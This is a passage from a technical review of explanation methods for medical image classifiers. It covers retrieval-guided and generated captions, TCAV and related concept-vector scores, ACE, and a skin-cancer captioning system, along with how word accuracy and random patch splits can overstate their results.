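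A model can also answer correctly without using the image. In *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* (2026), Zhang, Zhou and colleagues asked 17 models whether lymph nodes contained cancer, supplying the whole slide, the marked lesion or a blank image. Most models gave identical answers in all three conditions. The team also used a larger set of questions, from which they removed those that general-purpose models could guess. On the remaining questions, the slide model SlideChat was right 44.7% of the time with the slide and 41.0% with a blank image.

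These were multiple-choice questions, so the result doesn't carry over directly to captions. In a closer comparison, Tran and colleagues trained BioGPT on the Munich reports without any images. Its text contained about 44% of the dermatological keywords in the originals, against about 64% for HistoGPT. The image clearly helped, but training on the reports alone was enough to reach more than two-thirds of HistoGPT's score. One possible remedy is to restrict captions to a controlled vocabulary, as one skin cancer experiment did. Another is to take the wording from experts.

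### Borrowing captions from similar images

Hoq, Uegami and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Guided Generation for Safer Histopathology Image Captioning*, took the second course. They used ARCH, a collection of 7,563 tissue images with expert captions from textbooks and journal articles. An encoder first computes an embedding for every image. For a new image with embedding u, the system finds the three images whose embeddings v have the highest cosine similarity,

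cos(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

which is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction. A language model then condenses the three expert captions into one. It works only from those captions, so any finding it reports should have come from a person who had examined a similar image. A sceptical reader can look up the three sources.

For comparison, the team had MedGemma, Google's medical vision-language model, write captions from the images alone. They scored each caption by its cosine similarity to the original expert caption, using embeddings from a biomedical text model.

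| Method | Mean similarity to expert caption |
|---|---|
| Retrieval with UNI2 | 0.604 |
| Retrieval with CONCH | 0.518 |
| Retrieval with PathDINO | 0.500 |
| MedGemma, no retrieval | 0.473 |
| Retrieval with KimiaNet | 0.450 |
| Retrieval with Virchow | 0.437 |

Retrieval gave a clear gain with the best encoder but did worse than MedGemma with two of the five. If the encoder finds the wrong neighbours, the language model will still write a fluent summary, but of the wrong captions.

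The gain may also come partly from style. The retrieved captions come from the same books and articles as the reference captions, so they share phrasing that MedGemma was unlikely to use on its own. The team excluded each image from its own search results, but ARCH contains duplicate and near-duplicate captions, so a closely related image could remain in the results. Hoq and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of similarity does not fully capture clinical correctness.

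They therefore asked a pathologist to review 20 random cases, each with one caption from each method, without revealing the diagnosis or which method produced which caption. The pathologist found that the retrieved captions used more terms for cell shape and tissue architecture, while MedGemma's were vaguer and sometimes got the anatomy wrong. Retrieval sometimes failed through what the team call concept mixing, where the three neighbours look alike but come from different diseases, and the summary blends them into a description that fits no real disease. In other cases, the summary repeated a very specific diagnosis from a neighbour's caption that the new image did not justify. A review of 20 cases by one reader is enough to identify these failures but not to estimate how often they happen.

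Retrieval shows where a caption came from but doesn't connect it to a classifier. A hospital could create that connection by searching with the classifier's own encoder, so that the neighbours are images the classifier represents in a similar way. For the invented ink-marked slide, all three neighbours might also have ink marks, which would be a useful clue for anyone who looked at the images, but the summary would still describe only the dysplasia.

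### Checking captions automatically

A second model can also catch confabulations by comparing the text with the image, a kind of check that Hendricks, Hu and colleagues used on sentences about birds. Matching models embed the image and the sentence in a shared space and compute their cosine similarity. For the check to work, two sentences with the same meaning should get about the same score.

Current matching models often give different results when the same diagnosis is worded differently. *PathLang* (Cheng, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of these models on five slide collections, keeping the slides and labels fixed and changing only the wording of the diagnoses, for example from "Metastatic carcinoma involving lymph node" to "Nodal metastatic carcinoma". Six pathologists checked that the meaning stayed the same. On a task with four possible stages of lymph-node disease, averaging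 over nine wordings instead of using one chosen at random raised the accuracy of one model, MUSK, from 27% to about 60%. It lowered the accuracy of another, PathGen-CLIP, from 30% to about 8%, well below the 25% expected from guessing.

*PathLang* excludes models that write text, so it cannot show which captioning model is best. It does show that an automatic check could reject a true sentence or accept a false one because of how the sentence is worded.

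### A rationale for a retinal diagnosis

Unlike the captioning models described so far, some receive input from a classifier, usually the predicted label. In one mode of HistoGPT, a separate classifier chooses the diagnosis, and HistoGPT then completes a report that begins with that diagnosis. A reader could easily mistake the findings in that report for the classifier's reasons.

*From Pixels to Explanations* (Khokhar, Gravino and colleagues, 2026) offers text of this kind as an explanation, though in eye imaging rather than pathology. The classifier grades retinal photographs for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the eye's blood vessels caused by diabetes, on a five-step scale from none to proliferative. A vision-language model then receives the photograph, the predicted grade and the probabilities of all five grades, and writes two to four sentences of rationale.

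The main prompt sensibly requires the model to describe only clearly visible findings, state uncertainty, and label any general statement about the grade as generic. These instructions may well reduce confabulation, but they cannot make the text faithful.

Let x be the photograph, g the grade and p the five probabilities. The model draws its rationale T from

P(T | x, g, p)

The classifier's internal features can affect T only by changing g or p. Suppose classifier A detects small haemorrhages, while classifier B relies on a yellowish tint left by the camera at a clinic with sicker patients. Both grade the same photograph "moderate" with a probability of 90% and assign the same probabilities to the other four grades. The two prompts are then identical, so the model is equally likely to write any given sentence for A and for B. If the rationale mentions haemorrhages, it happens to be right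 about A but misleads the reader about B.

The published examples suggest that the model takes a good deal of its wording from the prompt. For a healthy eye, the prompt listed six kinds of finding as examples, and the rationale reported that all six were absent, in the same order. The heatmap for that image partly highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, but the rationale did not mention it. For a moderate case, the rationale stated that the AI had predicted moderate retinopathy and that this grade is characterised by microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the vessels) and haemorrhages. This is close to what Hendricks and colleagues called a definition, a text written from the label alone. Giving the model a false grade, as they did with bird species, would show how much of the text depends on the label.

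The scoring also favours such text. The dataset has no rationales by doctors, so Khokhar and colleagues compared the output with a standard description of each grade. A model that recited that description would score very well. They also measured coverage, the share of ten retinal terms that appear anywhere in the text. The rationale for the healthy eye would score 0.7 because it contains seven of the terms, although it uses most of them to say that a finding is absent. The better of the two language models they tried also averaged 0.7.

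Khokhar and colleagues warn that coverage does not guarantee faithfulness and that doctors should treat a rationale as a reason to look more closely. Swapping one language model for the other left the classifier's accuracy at 84.4%, which they take as confirmation that the text is a separate layer. A better rationale is therefore not evidence that the grade is better founded.

Using one model to both classify and explain does not solve the problem by itself. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the models' answers and explanations were largely unconnected to the evidence in the breast images. A more promising approach is to tie the text generator to the classifier during training. *WeNLEX* (2026), which works on chest X-rays, converts the explanation back into an image and runs the classifier on it. Training penalises the text generator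 if the classifier's features or its prediction for that diagnosis differ from those for the original image. *CAuSE* (2025), which is not a medical system, guides a language model with the classifier's internal states. With either method, two classifiers that give the same answer could still lead to different text.

### When an independent description helps

A separate description can still be useful as a second opinion, even if it doesn't explain the classifier. Suppose the ink detector returns severe dysplasia for a slide that has ink but healthy tissue. If a captioning model describes "regular epithelium with normal nuclei", a pathologist who notices the conflict has good reason to examine the slide. HistoGPT produced a similar conflict within a single report when it correctly described the cells of one skin cancer, Bowenoid squamous cell carcinoma, but then diagnosed a different one.

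For this purpose, the captioning model should not receive the classifier's label, since it may then write a description to fit that label. Khokhar and colleagues give up this independence so that the rationale agrees with the grade. The two models should also make different mistakes, which is hard to arrange when so many groups build on the same few encoders. Tran and colleagues attribute the confusion of red blood cells with eosinophils partly to the encoder, and a classifier using the same encoder might share it. Different systems can also make the same mistake, as when four in the report-writing contest mistook one stomach lymphoma for a poorly differentiated adenocarcinoma, an error that inexperienced pathologists also make.

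False alarms are the other difficulty. If a classifier is wrong on 50 of 1,000 slides, and a captioning model contradicts 80% of the wrong diagnoses but also 20% of the right ones, it would raise 40 justified alarms and 190 false ones. About five in six alarms would waste the pathologist's time. The captioning model's value depends on how doctors react to captions, and on whether they keep checking after the first few dozen false alarms. And if a slide has both ink and dysplasia, an accurate caption will agree with the ink detector's diagnosis and raise no alarm.

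## Concept vectors: testing whether a classifier responds to a named feature

Unlike separate captioning models, concept vectors start from the classifier's internal numbers. Researchers collect images that show a named tissue feature, find the direction in the embedding space that these images share, and measure whether the classifier's output rises as an embedding moves in that direction. This produces a score for each concept instead of a sentence.

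### From example images to a direction

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced the method, called testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. Their running example is whether stripes matter to a network that recognises zebras. In pathology, the concept might be necrosis and the class high-grade cancer.

The user first picks a layer of the trained network. Let Φ(x) be the numbers in that layer for image x, and let f(x) be the network's score for the class. The user runs two sets of images through the network, one showing the concept and one drawn at random, and fits a flat boundary that separates the two sets of Φ(x):

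v · Φ + b = 0

The concept vector v is perpendicular to the boundary and points to the side where the concept images lie. The network stays unchanged. In some of the team's tests, 30 images from a search engine were enough to define a concept.

For each image of the class, the sensitivity S is the rate at which the score changes as Φ(x) moves along v:

S(x) = ∂f/∂Φ(x) · v

If S is positive, a small step towards the concept would raise the class score. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images with a positive S. A score of 0.9 for necrosis would mean that a small step towards necrosis raises the high-grade score for 90% of high-grade images, while a score near 0.5 suggests no consistent effect.

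The fit produces a boundary between any two sets of images, even two random ones. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the fit with fresh random images, typically 500 times, and keep a concept only if a t-test shows that its scores differ from 0.5.

To check the TCAV scores, the researchers needed networks whose reliance on the picture or the caption was known. They wrote captions onto photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, then trained four networks on versions of the data with different proportions of wrong captions. They measured how much each network relied on the picture by testing it on photographs without captions. For cabs, accuracy stayed high and so did the TCAV score for the picture. For cucumbers, both rose as the captions in the training data became less reliable. The researchers also showed heatmaps from two of the networks to 50 people, who correctly judged whether the picture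 or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

This experiment suited the method because the team could produce a caption without a cab. A pathologist will find it much harder to collect patches that show enlarged nuclei but none of the other changes that accompany cancer.

Kim and colleagues also tested a network that grades diabetic retinopathy. For the most severe grade, the findings that doctors use scored high. For mild disease, a finding typical of moderate disease also scored high, and the network often graded mild cases as moderate. The doctor they consulted wanted to reduce the weight the network gave that finding.

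### Measuring a feature instead of sorting images by it

Many features in pathology vary by degree. Every nucleus has an area, so patches can't be sorted into those with and without "nuclear area". *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology* (Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller, 2018) replaces the boundary with a regression. It uses least squares to find the vector v that brings v · Φ(xⱼ) as close as possible to cⱼ over all the patches, where cⱼ is the average nuclear area in patch j. This vector points towards larger nuclei. R², the share of the variation in nuclear area that the fit captures, indicates how well the layer encodes nuclear area.

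The formula for S is the same as before, with f as the predicted probability of tumour. Because TCAV counts only the signs of S, Graziani and colleagues added a second score:

Br = R² × (mean of S / standard deviation of S)

Br is positive if higher values of the measure push the output towards tumour and negative if they push it away. It is close to zero if the regression fits badly or if the sensitivities largely cancel out.

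In an invented example, a layer has two numbers, the vector for nuclear area is (0.6, 0.8), and the vector for elongation of the nuclei is (0.8, −0.6). Both regressions have an R² of 0.5. Four patches give these sensitivities:

| Patch | ∂f/∂Φ | S for area | S for elongation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.22, 0.21) | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| 2 | (0.38, 0.34) | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 3 | (0.30, 0.15) | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| 4 | (0.06, 0.58) | 0.5 | −0.30 |

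For patch 1, the sensitivity to area is 0.6 × 0.22 + 0.8 × 0.21 = 0.3. All four sensitivities to area are positive, so its TCAV score is 1. Their mean is 0.4 and their standard deviation is 0.1, so Br is 0.5 × 4 = 2. Elongation has a fairly high TCAV score of 0.75, but its mean sensitivity is zero, so its Br is also zero.

Graziani and colleagues then divide every Br by the largest absolute value among the concepts, so the 2 for area becomes 1. If they added a concept with a raw Br of −8, its score would become −1 and area's score would drop to 0.25, although neither area nor the classifier had changed.

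Neither score measures how strong an effect is. The ink detector from the earlier invented example computes its score as 0.2d + 4i − 2, where d stands for dysplasia and i for ink. With one concept vector of length 1 along d and another along i, each slide's sensitivity S is 0.2p(1 − p) for dysplasia and 4p(1 − p) for ink, where p is the predicted probability. Both are always positive, so both concepts have a TCAV score of 1. Br divides the mean sensitivity by the standard deviation, which cancels the factors 0.2 and 4, so Br is also the same for both concepts if their R² values are equal. The detector's greater reliance on ink shows only in the sensitivities, which are 20 times larger for ink, and a report that lists only TCAV or Br would omit them.

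### Nuclear texture in a lymph node classifier

Graziani and colleagues applied their method to a classifier that detects breast cancer in lymph nodes. They took ResNet101, a 101-layer residual network already trained on everyday photographs, and trained it further on more than 40,000 patches from the public Camelyon16 and Camelyon17 collections. It correctly classified 92.4% of validation patches as tumour or non-tumour. A patch classifier from a leading system in the Camelyon17 challenge reached 98.7%.

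The concepts came from the Nottingham system, which pathologists use to grade breast cancer partly by the size, shape and texture of the nuclei. To measure them, the team used 300 patches of breast tissue from a separate dataset in which annotators had outlined the nuclei. They computed six averages for each patch:

- the area of the nuclei
- their eccentricity, or how elongated they are
- their Euler number, which is the number of separate pieces in a shape minus the number of holes
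- contrast, which is high when neighbouring pixels differ sharply in brightness
- correlation, a texture measure that is high when neighbouring pixels have similar brightness
- angular second moment, which is high for uniform texture

They then computed sensitivities on 300 Camelyon17 patches. Contrast had a TCAV score of 0.75 and a Br of 0.25, so higher contrast in the nuclei tended to move the output towards tumour. Correlation had a TCAV score of 0.1 and a Br of −1, so smoother texture moved the output away from tumour in about nine patches out of ten. Br is scaled so that the largest of the six values has a magnitude of 1. Correlation's −1 therefore means only that its raw Br was the largest of the six, about four times that of contrast.

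TCAV can rate a concept as significant even when its vector is badly fitted, as happened with the Euler number. Its R² was close to zero on average and varied considerably between runs, which suggests that its vectors were little more than random directions. An outlined nucleus is normally one piece without holes, so there may have been hardly any variation to fit. The Euler number still passed the TCAV significance test with a p-value of 0.01, right at the team's threshold, but failed the Br test with a p-value of 1.0. TCAV does not account for how well the vector fits, whereas Br multiplies by R² and so shrinks a badly fitted concept's score towards zero. Eccentricity failed both tests, and the other four measures passed both.

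Graziani and colleagues go somewhat too far when they read the results on texture as agreement with the Nottingham system, which treats unusually dark nuclei as a sign of abnormality. Their classifier separates tumour from normal lymph node and does not grade anything. A normal lymph node consists mostly of lymphocytes, whose small nuclei differ from tumour nuclei in many ways, and the network might use any of these differences. They also found that contrast had the strongest correlation with the network's predictions, at 0.41, but a feature that merely accompanies the one the network uses would show such a correlation too.

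### Decodability, sensitivity and reliance

Readers can take a high concept score as support for three separate claims:

- Decodability: a linear fit can recover the concept from the layer. The boundary's accuracy or the regression's R² is evidence for this.
- Sensitivity: the output changes when the numbers in the layer move along the concept vector. S measures this directly, and TCAV and Br summarise it.
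- Reliance: the presence of the concept in real images changes the output.

A concept can be decodable without affecting the output. For example, the encoder might record the scanner's tint while the classifier gives it no weight. A classifier can also be sensitive to a concept without relying on it. If all of a hospital's slides come from one scanner, tint cannot explain why the classifier gives them different diagnoses, even if a step in the "yellower" direction would change every diagnosis.

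*Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) similarly distinguishes between the concepts a network represents and those it uses. To study the difference, the team generated Elements, a dataset of artificial images of coloured and textured shapes, and controlled which concepts determine each class.

*Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) goes slightly beyond measuring the slope, as TCAV does, by shifting a layer's activations along the concept vector and recording how the prediction changes. The shifted activations may still not correspond to any real tissue. A later skin cancer experiment moved the images themselves along concept vectors.

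### Features that occur together

In one version of the Elements dataset, triangles were the only shapes that could be red. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to find striped triangles and computed TCAV scores for each concept. Stripes and triangles scored high, as they should, but so did red. The network had found all 2,374 images with a striped triangle, whatever its colour, so it was unlikely to be using red. Red scored high because its concept vector pointed partly towards triangles.

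Tissue features occur together far more often than coloured shapes do. Suppose the hospital with the ink detector takes its examples of dysplasia from its own archive, where dysplasia nearly always appears with ink. In the two-number embedding, the fitted vector would be close to (0.71, 0.71) instead of (1, 0). The score's slope along that vector would be 0.71 × 0.2 + 0.71 × 4, or about 3, compared with 0.2 for dysplasia alone. The hospital would take this as strong evidence that its classifier responds to dysplasia, when nearly all of the effect is due to ink.

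Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, showed how correlated features can mislead an audit of a skin cancer classifier. They trained the classifier on close-up photographs of skin, then added an artificial microscope lens to the audit images, mostly those of melanoma. The classifier had never seen this artefact, so it could not have learned to rely on it. As they raised the correlation between lens and melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94, the lens became more important according to a linear probe, which tests only whether a feature can be decoded. Its importance reached as much as 12% of the total over all concepts. Two scores based on concept vectors fluctuated but stayed high throughout.

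Their alternative, ICON, analyzes all the concepts and the diagnosis together to compute how much of a layer's variation each concept explains. Where concepts overlap, it assigns the shared part to the strongest one. It also reports how much variation none of the concepts explains, which can show that the list is incomplete. ICON attributed less than 1% of the variation in the last two layers of the clean classifier to the lens. Across classifiers trained on data with an increasingly strong association between the lens and melanoma, the lens's share of the final score rose from about 0 to 43%.

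The layer-by-layer results show especially clearly that a feature can be decodable from a classifier without the classifier relying on it. The early layers represented the lens in both the clean classifier and one that had learned the shortcut, only because it was in the images. In the clean classifier, it disappeared several layers before the output.

ICON gives an estimate. In simulations with a known answer, its error in the second-to-last layer was 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.39 for the best of seven other methods. The rule for overlapping concepts is also a convention. If ink and dysplasia appear together on almost every slide in an audit, no statistical rule can separate them with confidence, so the hospital needs slides that have one without the other.

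### The choice of layer

Each concept vector belongs to one layer, and tests at different layers can produce opposite results. In Elements, Nicolson and colleagues found that the concept of a cross had a positive influence on the class "solid red squares" in one layer and a negative one in the next. In a network trained on everyday photographs, stripes appeared to matter for tigers and leopards in a late layer but not in earlier ones.

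Detection accuracy doesn't show which layer's result to trust, because a linear boundary detected shapes with over 93% accuracy in every layer of the Elements network and stripes with over 96% accuracy in every tested layer of the other network. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the vectors represent different components of the same concept, since later layers represent more complex features. They also proved that vectors in two layers can have the same effect on every image only if the calculation between the layers takes a very particular form, which they think is unlikely in practice.

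Layers usually agreed on the direction of the effect. The team scored their agreement from 0 for an even split to 1 for full agreement, and the average was 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for the photographs. However, 23% of the combinations of concept and class in Elements and 14% in the photographs scored 0.5 or less. *E-TCAV* (2026) reports the same disagreement between layers. Nicolson and colleagues recommend computing vectors in several layers, which at least reveals contradictions. When they did this for a melanoma classifier, a ruler in the photograph seemed to count towards malignancy in one layer and against it in another, and they drew no conclusion about rulers.

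### The choice of example images

TCAV scores depend on the random images as well as the concept images. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) note that the same classifier and concept might give a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. They prove that the variance of the concept vector falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random images. The variance of the TCAV score may not fall in the same way, because TCAV counts only the signs of the sensitivities, and a slight change in the vector can flip the sign for an image whose sensitivity is near zero. Averaging over several runs reduces the problem. *α-TCAV*, by Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), instead replaces the all-or-nothing count with a smooth function.

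Using more random images makes the result more stable, but those images may still be the wrong comparison. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) note in *Concept activation vectors* that the choice of images without the concept is rather arbitrary and can strongly affect the vector. They also devised an attack that adjusts the vector to push TCAV scores towards 0 or 1, so a developer could in principle tune an explanation to look reassuring.

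For the melanoma classifier, Nicolson and colleagues fitted vectors for clinical features such as irregular blood vessels, using 70 images for each feature. The boundaries separating these images from random skin images were right only 50% to 65% of the time, little better than guessing. The TCAV scores still looked sensible, with irregular features counting towards malignancy as a dermatologist would expect.

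When the team compared images of each feature with images that experts had marked as lacking it, accuracy rose to between 60% and 75%. But the vectors for opposite features, such as regular and irregular vessels, were now often more similar to each other than to any other feature's vector, probably because both had the same comparison images. The team concluded that neither set of vectors could support a meaningful TCAV score. A user who saw only the scores would have had no reason to doubt them. Concept scores, like captions, can therefore be plausible without being faithful.

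### Concepts found by an algorithm

Automated concept-based explanation (ACE), a method first developed for everyday photographs, does not require anyone to choose concepts in advance. It cuts images of a class into segments at several scales, groups segments with similar embeddings into clusters, treats the clusters as concepts and computes a TCAV score for each. An expert then examines each cluster to work out what its segments have in common.

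Sauter, Lodde and colleagues (2022) tried this on skin tissue in *Validating Automatic Concept-Based Explanations for AI-Based Digital Histopathology*. They built faults into the training of several small networks and checked whether ACE would reveal those faults.

To introduce a measurement bias, the team took melanoma slides from one collection and slides of other skin cancers from another, without correcting the colour differences. The network classified every test image correctly, and ACE returned a single significant concept. Its segments varied in cell shape and texture but all came from the same collection. The team found this hard to see by eye and confirmed it by listing the segments' sources.

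To create a sampling bias, the researchers left out slides containing reticular dermis, the deeper, collagen-rich layer of the skin, when training a network to detect basal cell carcinoma. ACE then found five significant concepts for healthy tissue, some of them showing collagen, and only one for cancer. For a network trained without the bias, it found one for healthy tissue and four for cancer. Both networks had a perfect AUROC of 1.0, so AUROC did not reveal the difference. A third fault, too few cancer patches during training, produced almost the same pattern of scores, so the user could tell that there was a fault but not which one.

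In the most informative test, the team drew a red square in the corner of every cancer patch. The network classified the test patches perfectly. ACE produced a cluster in which every segment showed the square, which the team counted as a success. But the cluster's TCAV scores, 0.44 for cancer and 0.54 for healthy tissue, were not significant, so TCAV missed the shortcut that the clustering had found. A pathologist who looked only at significant concepts would not have seen the square, although an ordinary heatmap highlighted it clearly.

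ACE also proved hard to apply because it places each segment on a grey background, and the networks at first treated the segment's outline as a sign of cancer. The team solved this by training the networks on images with random areas replaced by grey, which doesn't help a hospital whose classifier is already trained. ACE cannot detect a bias that depends on position within a patch, because it crops segments out of their surroundings.

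Sauter and colleagues had expected the concepts to be more intuitive than heatmaps, as other researchers had reported for everyday images. ACE can explain how a network recognises golf balls by showing dimples and grass, which anyone understands. Interpreting small pieces of skin tissue requires a pathologist's knowledge, and even with that knowledge the team found it difficult to make a diagnosis from them. They also found the bar charts of concept scores abstract. These were the team's own impressions, not the results of a study with readers.

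### Concept scores next to captions

Concept vectors add a measured link to the classifier's output, which a caption alone does not provide. The two retinal classifiers described earlier, one responding to haemorrhages and the other to a yellow tint, could receive the same written rationale. But if a concept vector for haemorrhages were fitted separately in each, the two classifiers' outputs could have quite different sensitivities to it.

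Concept vectors test only the features a user has chosen, whereas a captioning model can mention one that nobody chose, such as a fold in the tissue. Innani and colleagues observe that researchers underuse concept methods because expert labels for concepts are expensive and vary between pathologists. ACE avoids the labelling, but someone still has to interpret its clusters. Methods that describe an embedding with a few concepts from a long list still depend on that list.

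Good examples for ink are fairly easy to get. The hospital could scan 50 marked slides, wipe the ink off the glass and scan them again. The tissue is the same in both scans, so the average difference between the two sets of embeddings would give a concept vector for ink with very little dysplasia mixed in.

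## Captions and concept vectors combined: the skin cancer experiment

A pathologist may struggle to judge what a numerical concept score stands for. One way to find out is to move an image along the concept vector and see how it changes. In 2022 Simon Thomas, then finishing a doctorate at the University of Queensland, and others combined this idea with written captions. Their system describes small patches of skin in the terms pathologists use and can redraw a patch with more or less of a named feature.

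### Basal cell carcinoma, without captions

Thomas had explained the reasoning in a 2020 essay for the Digital Pathology Association. Pathologists can break an image down into its tissue types, including those irrelevant to the disease. When a classifier returns only "cancer" or "no cancer", its users can infer very little about how it represents the tissue, or how wrong that representation is. Thomas therefore wanted researchers to "learn models of the world directly" instead of training classifiers and analysing them afterwards. In a reply to a reader's comment, Thomas reported being less convinced than other people by good results on large test sets.

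For images, such a model is a generative model, which learns to produce new images resembling its training data. In *Characterization of tissue types in basal cell carcinoma images via generative modeling*, Thomas, Lefevre and colleagues (2021) trained a network to generate image patches of skin and encode real ones at the same time. They then fitted concept vectors in its embedding space for basal cell carcinoma, epidermis, keratin, inflammation and papillary dermis (the layer just under the epidermis).

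If w is a patch's embedding and c is a concept vector, the patch's score for that concept is

s = c · w

The team called a patch's set of scores a "conceptual summary". They could also compute the scores across a whole specimen and draw a separate heatmap for each concept, so the reader knows what each map is meant to show. Thomas reports that a simple linear classifier using the embeddings was right 86% to 98% of the time on six yes-or-no tasks, and that a small set of labelled patches was enough to define accurate vectors.

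Unlike TCAV scores, these scores measure only how far a patch lies along a concept vector. The 2021 study had no separate classifier to examine, and its summaries describe the tissue.

### 168 slides and a small vocabulary

In the 2022 experiment, the team kept the concept vectors and added captions. They studied intraepidermal carcinoma, an early skin cancer in which the abnormal cells are still confined to the epidermis, the skin's outer layer of living cells. They took 8,490 patches of 256 by 256 pixels from 168 slides and kept the epidermis horizontal, so each patch shows dead, flattened keratin at the top, the epidermis in the middle and the dermis below.

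Every patch came with a three-sentence caption, one sentence for each layer, written in a controlled vocabulary of pathology terms. *Representation Learning for Non-Melanoma Skin Cancer* (Thomas, 2022) is an interactive demonstration of a closely related model trained on 11,588 patches, and it includes a typical caption. It describes keratin with a broken basket-weave pattern (basket-weave is the loose texture of normal keratin) and some parakeratosis, meaning that cells have kept nuclei they should have lost. The epidermis shows severe dysplasia, and the dermis shows inflammation.

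A controlled vocabulary makes captions easier to score, because when each finding can be written only one way, a different word usually means a different finding. It also leaves less room for confabulation, because the captioning model won't produce the name of a rare tumour that never appeared in its training data.

However, the caption format, like that of the bladder reports, has no place to mention ink. The captions also give little detail. "Severe dysplasia" is close to a diagnosis of intraepidermal carcinoma, and a pathologist identifies it by crowded, enlarged, irregular nuclei that have lost their normal arrangement. The example caption mentions none of these features, so a doctor who doubts the diagnosis has very little to check it against.

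Keeping the epidermis horizontal makes the task easier because a network can learn that the top third of a patch is usually keratin. In practice, skin lies on a slide at any angle, and much of it is deep tissue with no epidermis in view, so someone has to find the right strip and turn it first. Another of the group's systems might help with this. It sorts skin into 12 classes, such as hair follicles, glands and the separate layers, and Thomas describes orienting sections as one of the routine jobs it was meant to lead towards.

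### From pixels to codes to words

The first component is a VQ-GAN (vector-quantised generative adversarial network), which compresses an image into a grid of entries from a fixed list and then rebuilds it. An encoder divides the patch into a grid of 16 by 16 positions and computes a vector for each. The network then replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a learned list, the codebook. For the vector z at a given position, the code is

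k = argminⱼ ‖z − eⱼ‖

where eⱼ is entry j of the codebook. As a small invented example, take a codebook with the three entries (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). A position with the vector (0.9, 0.2) is closest to the second entry, so the network stores only the number 2.

A decoder turns the grid of codes back into an image. During training, a second network learns to distinguish rebuilt patches from real ones, while the decoder learns to make them harder to tell apart. This is the "adversarial" part of the name. It encourages sharp, realistic texture but doesn't require that texture to match the original patch.

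Turning a patch into 256 codes makes captioning it similar to translating a sentence, because text is also a sequence of items from a fixed list. The team trained a small transformer that takes in the codes and writes the caption word by word, choosing from the few words in the controlled vocabulary.

However, codes are awkward for concept vectors because there is nothing halfway between entry 2 and entry 3 of a codebook, so one can't increase the inflammation slightly. The team therefore trained a separate autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it, to reduce the image features to 512 continuous numbers. A colour patch of this size has 196,608 pixel values, 384 times as many.

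In this space the team used linear classifiers to define vectors for five concepts, as in TCAV. To edit a patch with embedding w, the system computes

w′ = w + λc

and decodes w′ into an image. A positive λ adds the concept and a negative one removes it. Thomas's demonstration has sliders of this kind for dysplasia, inflammation and solar elastosis, which is sun damage to the fibres of the dermis, and one that runs from parakeratosis to basket-weave keratin.

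### What 92% of words amounts to

On test patches, the transformer got 92% of the words right, but many of those words are the same in every caption. An invented caption on the same pattern might read, "The upper layer shows basket weave keratosis. The epidermis shows severe dysplasia. The dermis shows mild inflammation." Ten of its 17 words ("the upper layer shows", "the epidermis shows", "the dermis shows") belong to the template, and the other seven describe the findings.

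An overall accuracy of 92% means that the transformer gets an average of 15.64 words right out of 17. If it always gets the ten template words right, as it should after seeing thousands of captions, then it averages 5.64 correct out of the seven words that carry findings, or about 81%. If it sometimes gets template words wrong, its accuracy on the findings is a little higher. That accuracy would also be higher for longer captions, at about 84% for a 20-word caption with ten words that carry findings.

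If errors on the seven words were independent, only about 22% of captions would have all seven right. The true share is probably larger because errors tend to cluster. For example, a model that writes "basket" will almost certainly also write "weave". Even so, many captions would contain a mistake.

Like BLEU, word accuracy treats all mistakes alike. A model that got the grade of dysplasia wrong for every patch but was otherwise perfect would score 16 out of 17, or 94%. That is higher than the reported result, yet the model would be useless for judging this cancer. A pathologist would learn much more from the accuracy for each sentence, especially for the grade of dysplasia.

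A comparison with guessing would also help. In the 17-word example, the template alone scores 59%. A model that ignored the image and always wrote the most common finding for each layer would score higher, reaching 79% if half of those guesses were right. The image would still improve the score, but by 13 percentage points rather than 92.

### Neighbouring patches in training and test data

Each slide has about 50 patches on average, and neighbouring patches overlap by two thirds. Many are therefore near-copies of their neighbours, and neighbours will often have the same caption. The 8,490 patches contain very roughly as much distinct tissue as 2,800 non-overlapping patches.

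This makes the split between training and test data important. Suppose a team assigns each patch at random, with 80% going to training. There is then a 96% chance that at least one of a test patch's two immediate neighbours is in the training data, and the model could caption the test patch using what it memorised from that neighbour. The 92% is a fair estimate for new patients only if each patient's patches were all kept on the same side of the split.

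Bussola, Maggio and colleagues (2019), in *AI slipping on tiles*, measured how much a random split can flatter a classifier. They trained the same networks twice on three public collections, once with patches divided at random and once with each patient's patches kept together. These are the accuracies for one type of classifier on validation patches:

| Task | Patches split at random | Patches split by patient |
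|---|---|---|
| Which of 11 organs the tissue comes from | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Heart failure or not | 98.0% | 92.7% |
| Benign or malignant breast tumour | 99.5% | 87.0% |
| Which of eight types of breast tumour | 95.9% | 67.9% |

The random split made no difference for telling a liver from a lung, which is easy in any patient, but it inflated accuracy on the eight types of breast tumour by a relative 41%. Grading dysplasia and choosing among terms for keratin seem closer to the breast tumour task, with fine distinctions and a limited number of patients. The caption results could therefore be considerably inflated if the images were not split by patient, although captions also contain template words that any model gets right.

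The problem also occurs in larger collections. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks*, traced patient identifiers through public sets of slides paired with text. In one set, WSI-Bench, 83.1% of test patients also appear in the training set. In another, WSI-VQA, no patient appears in both, but every test patient comes from a hospital that also supplied training slides. A model can still benefit from recognising a laboratory's stain or scanner, so even a split by patient would not show how well the skin captions work at another hospital.

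### Blurred dysplasia

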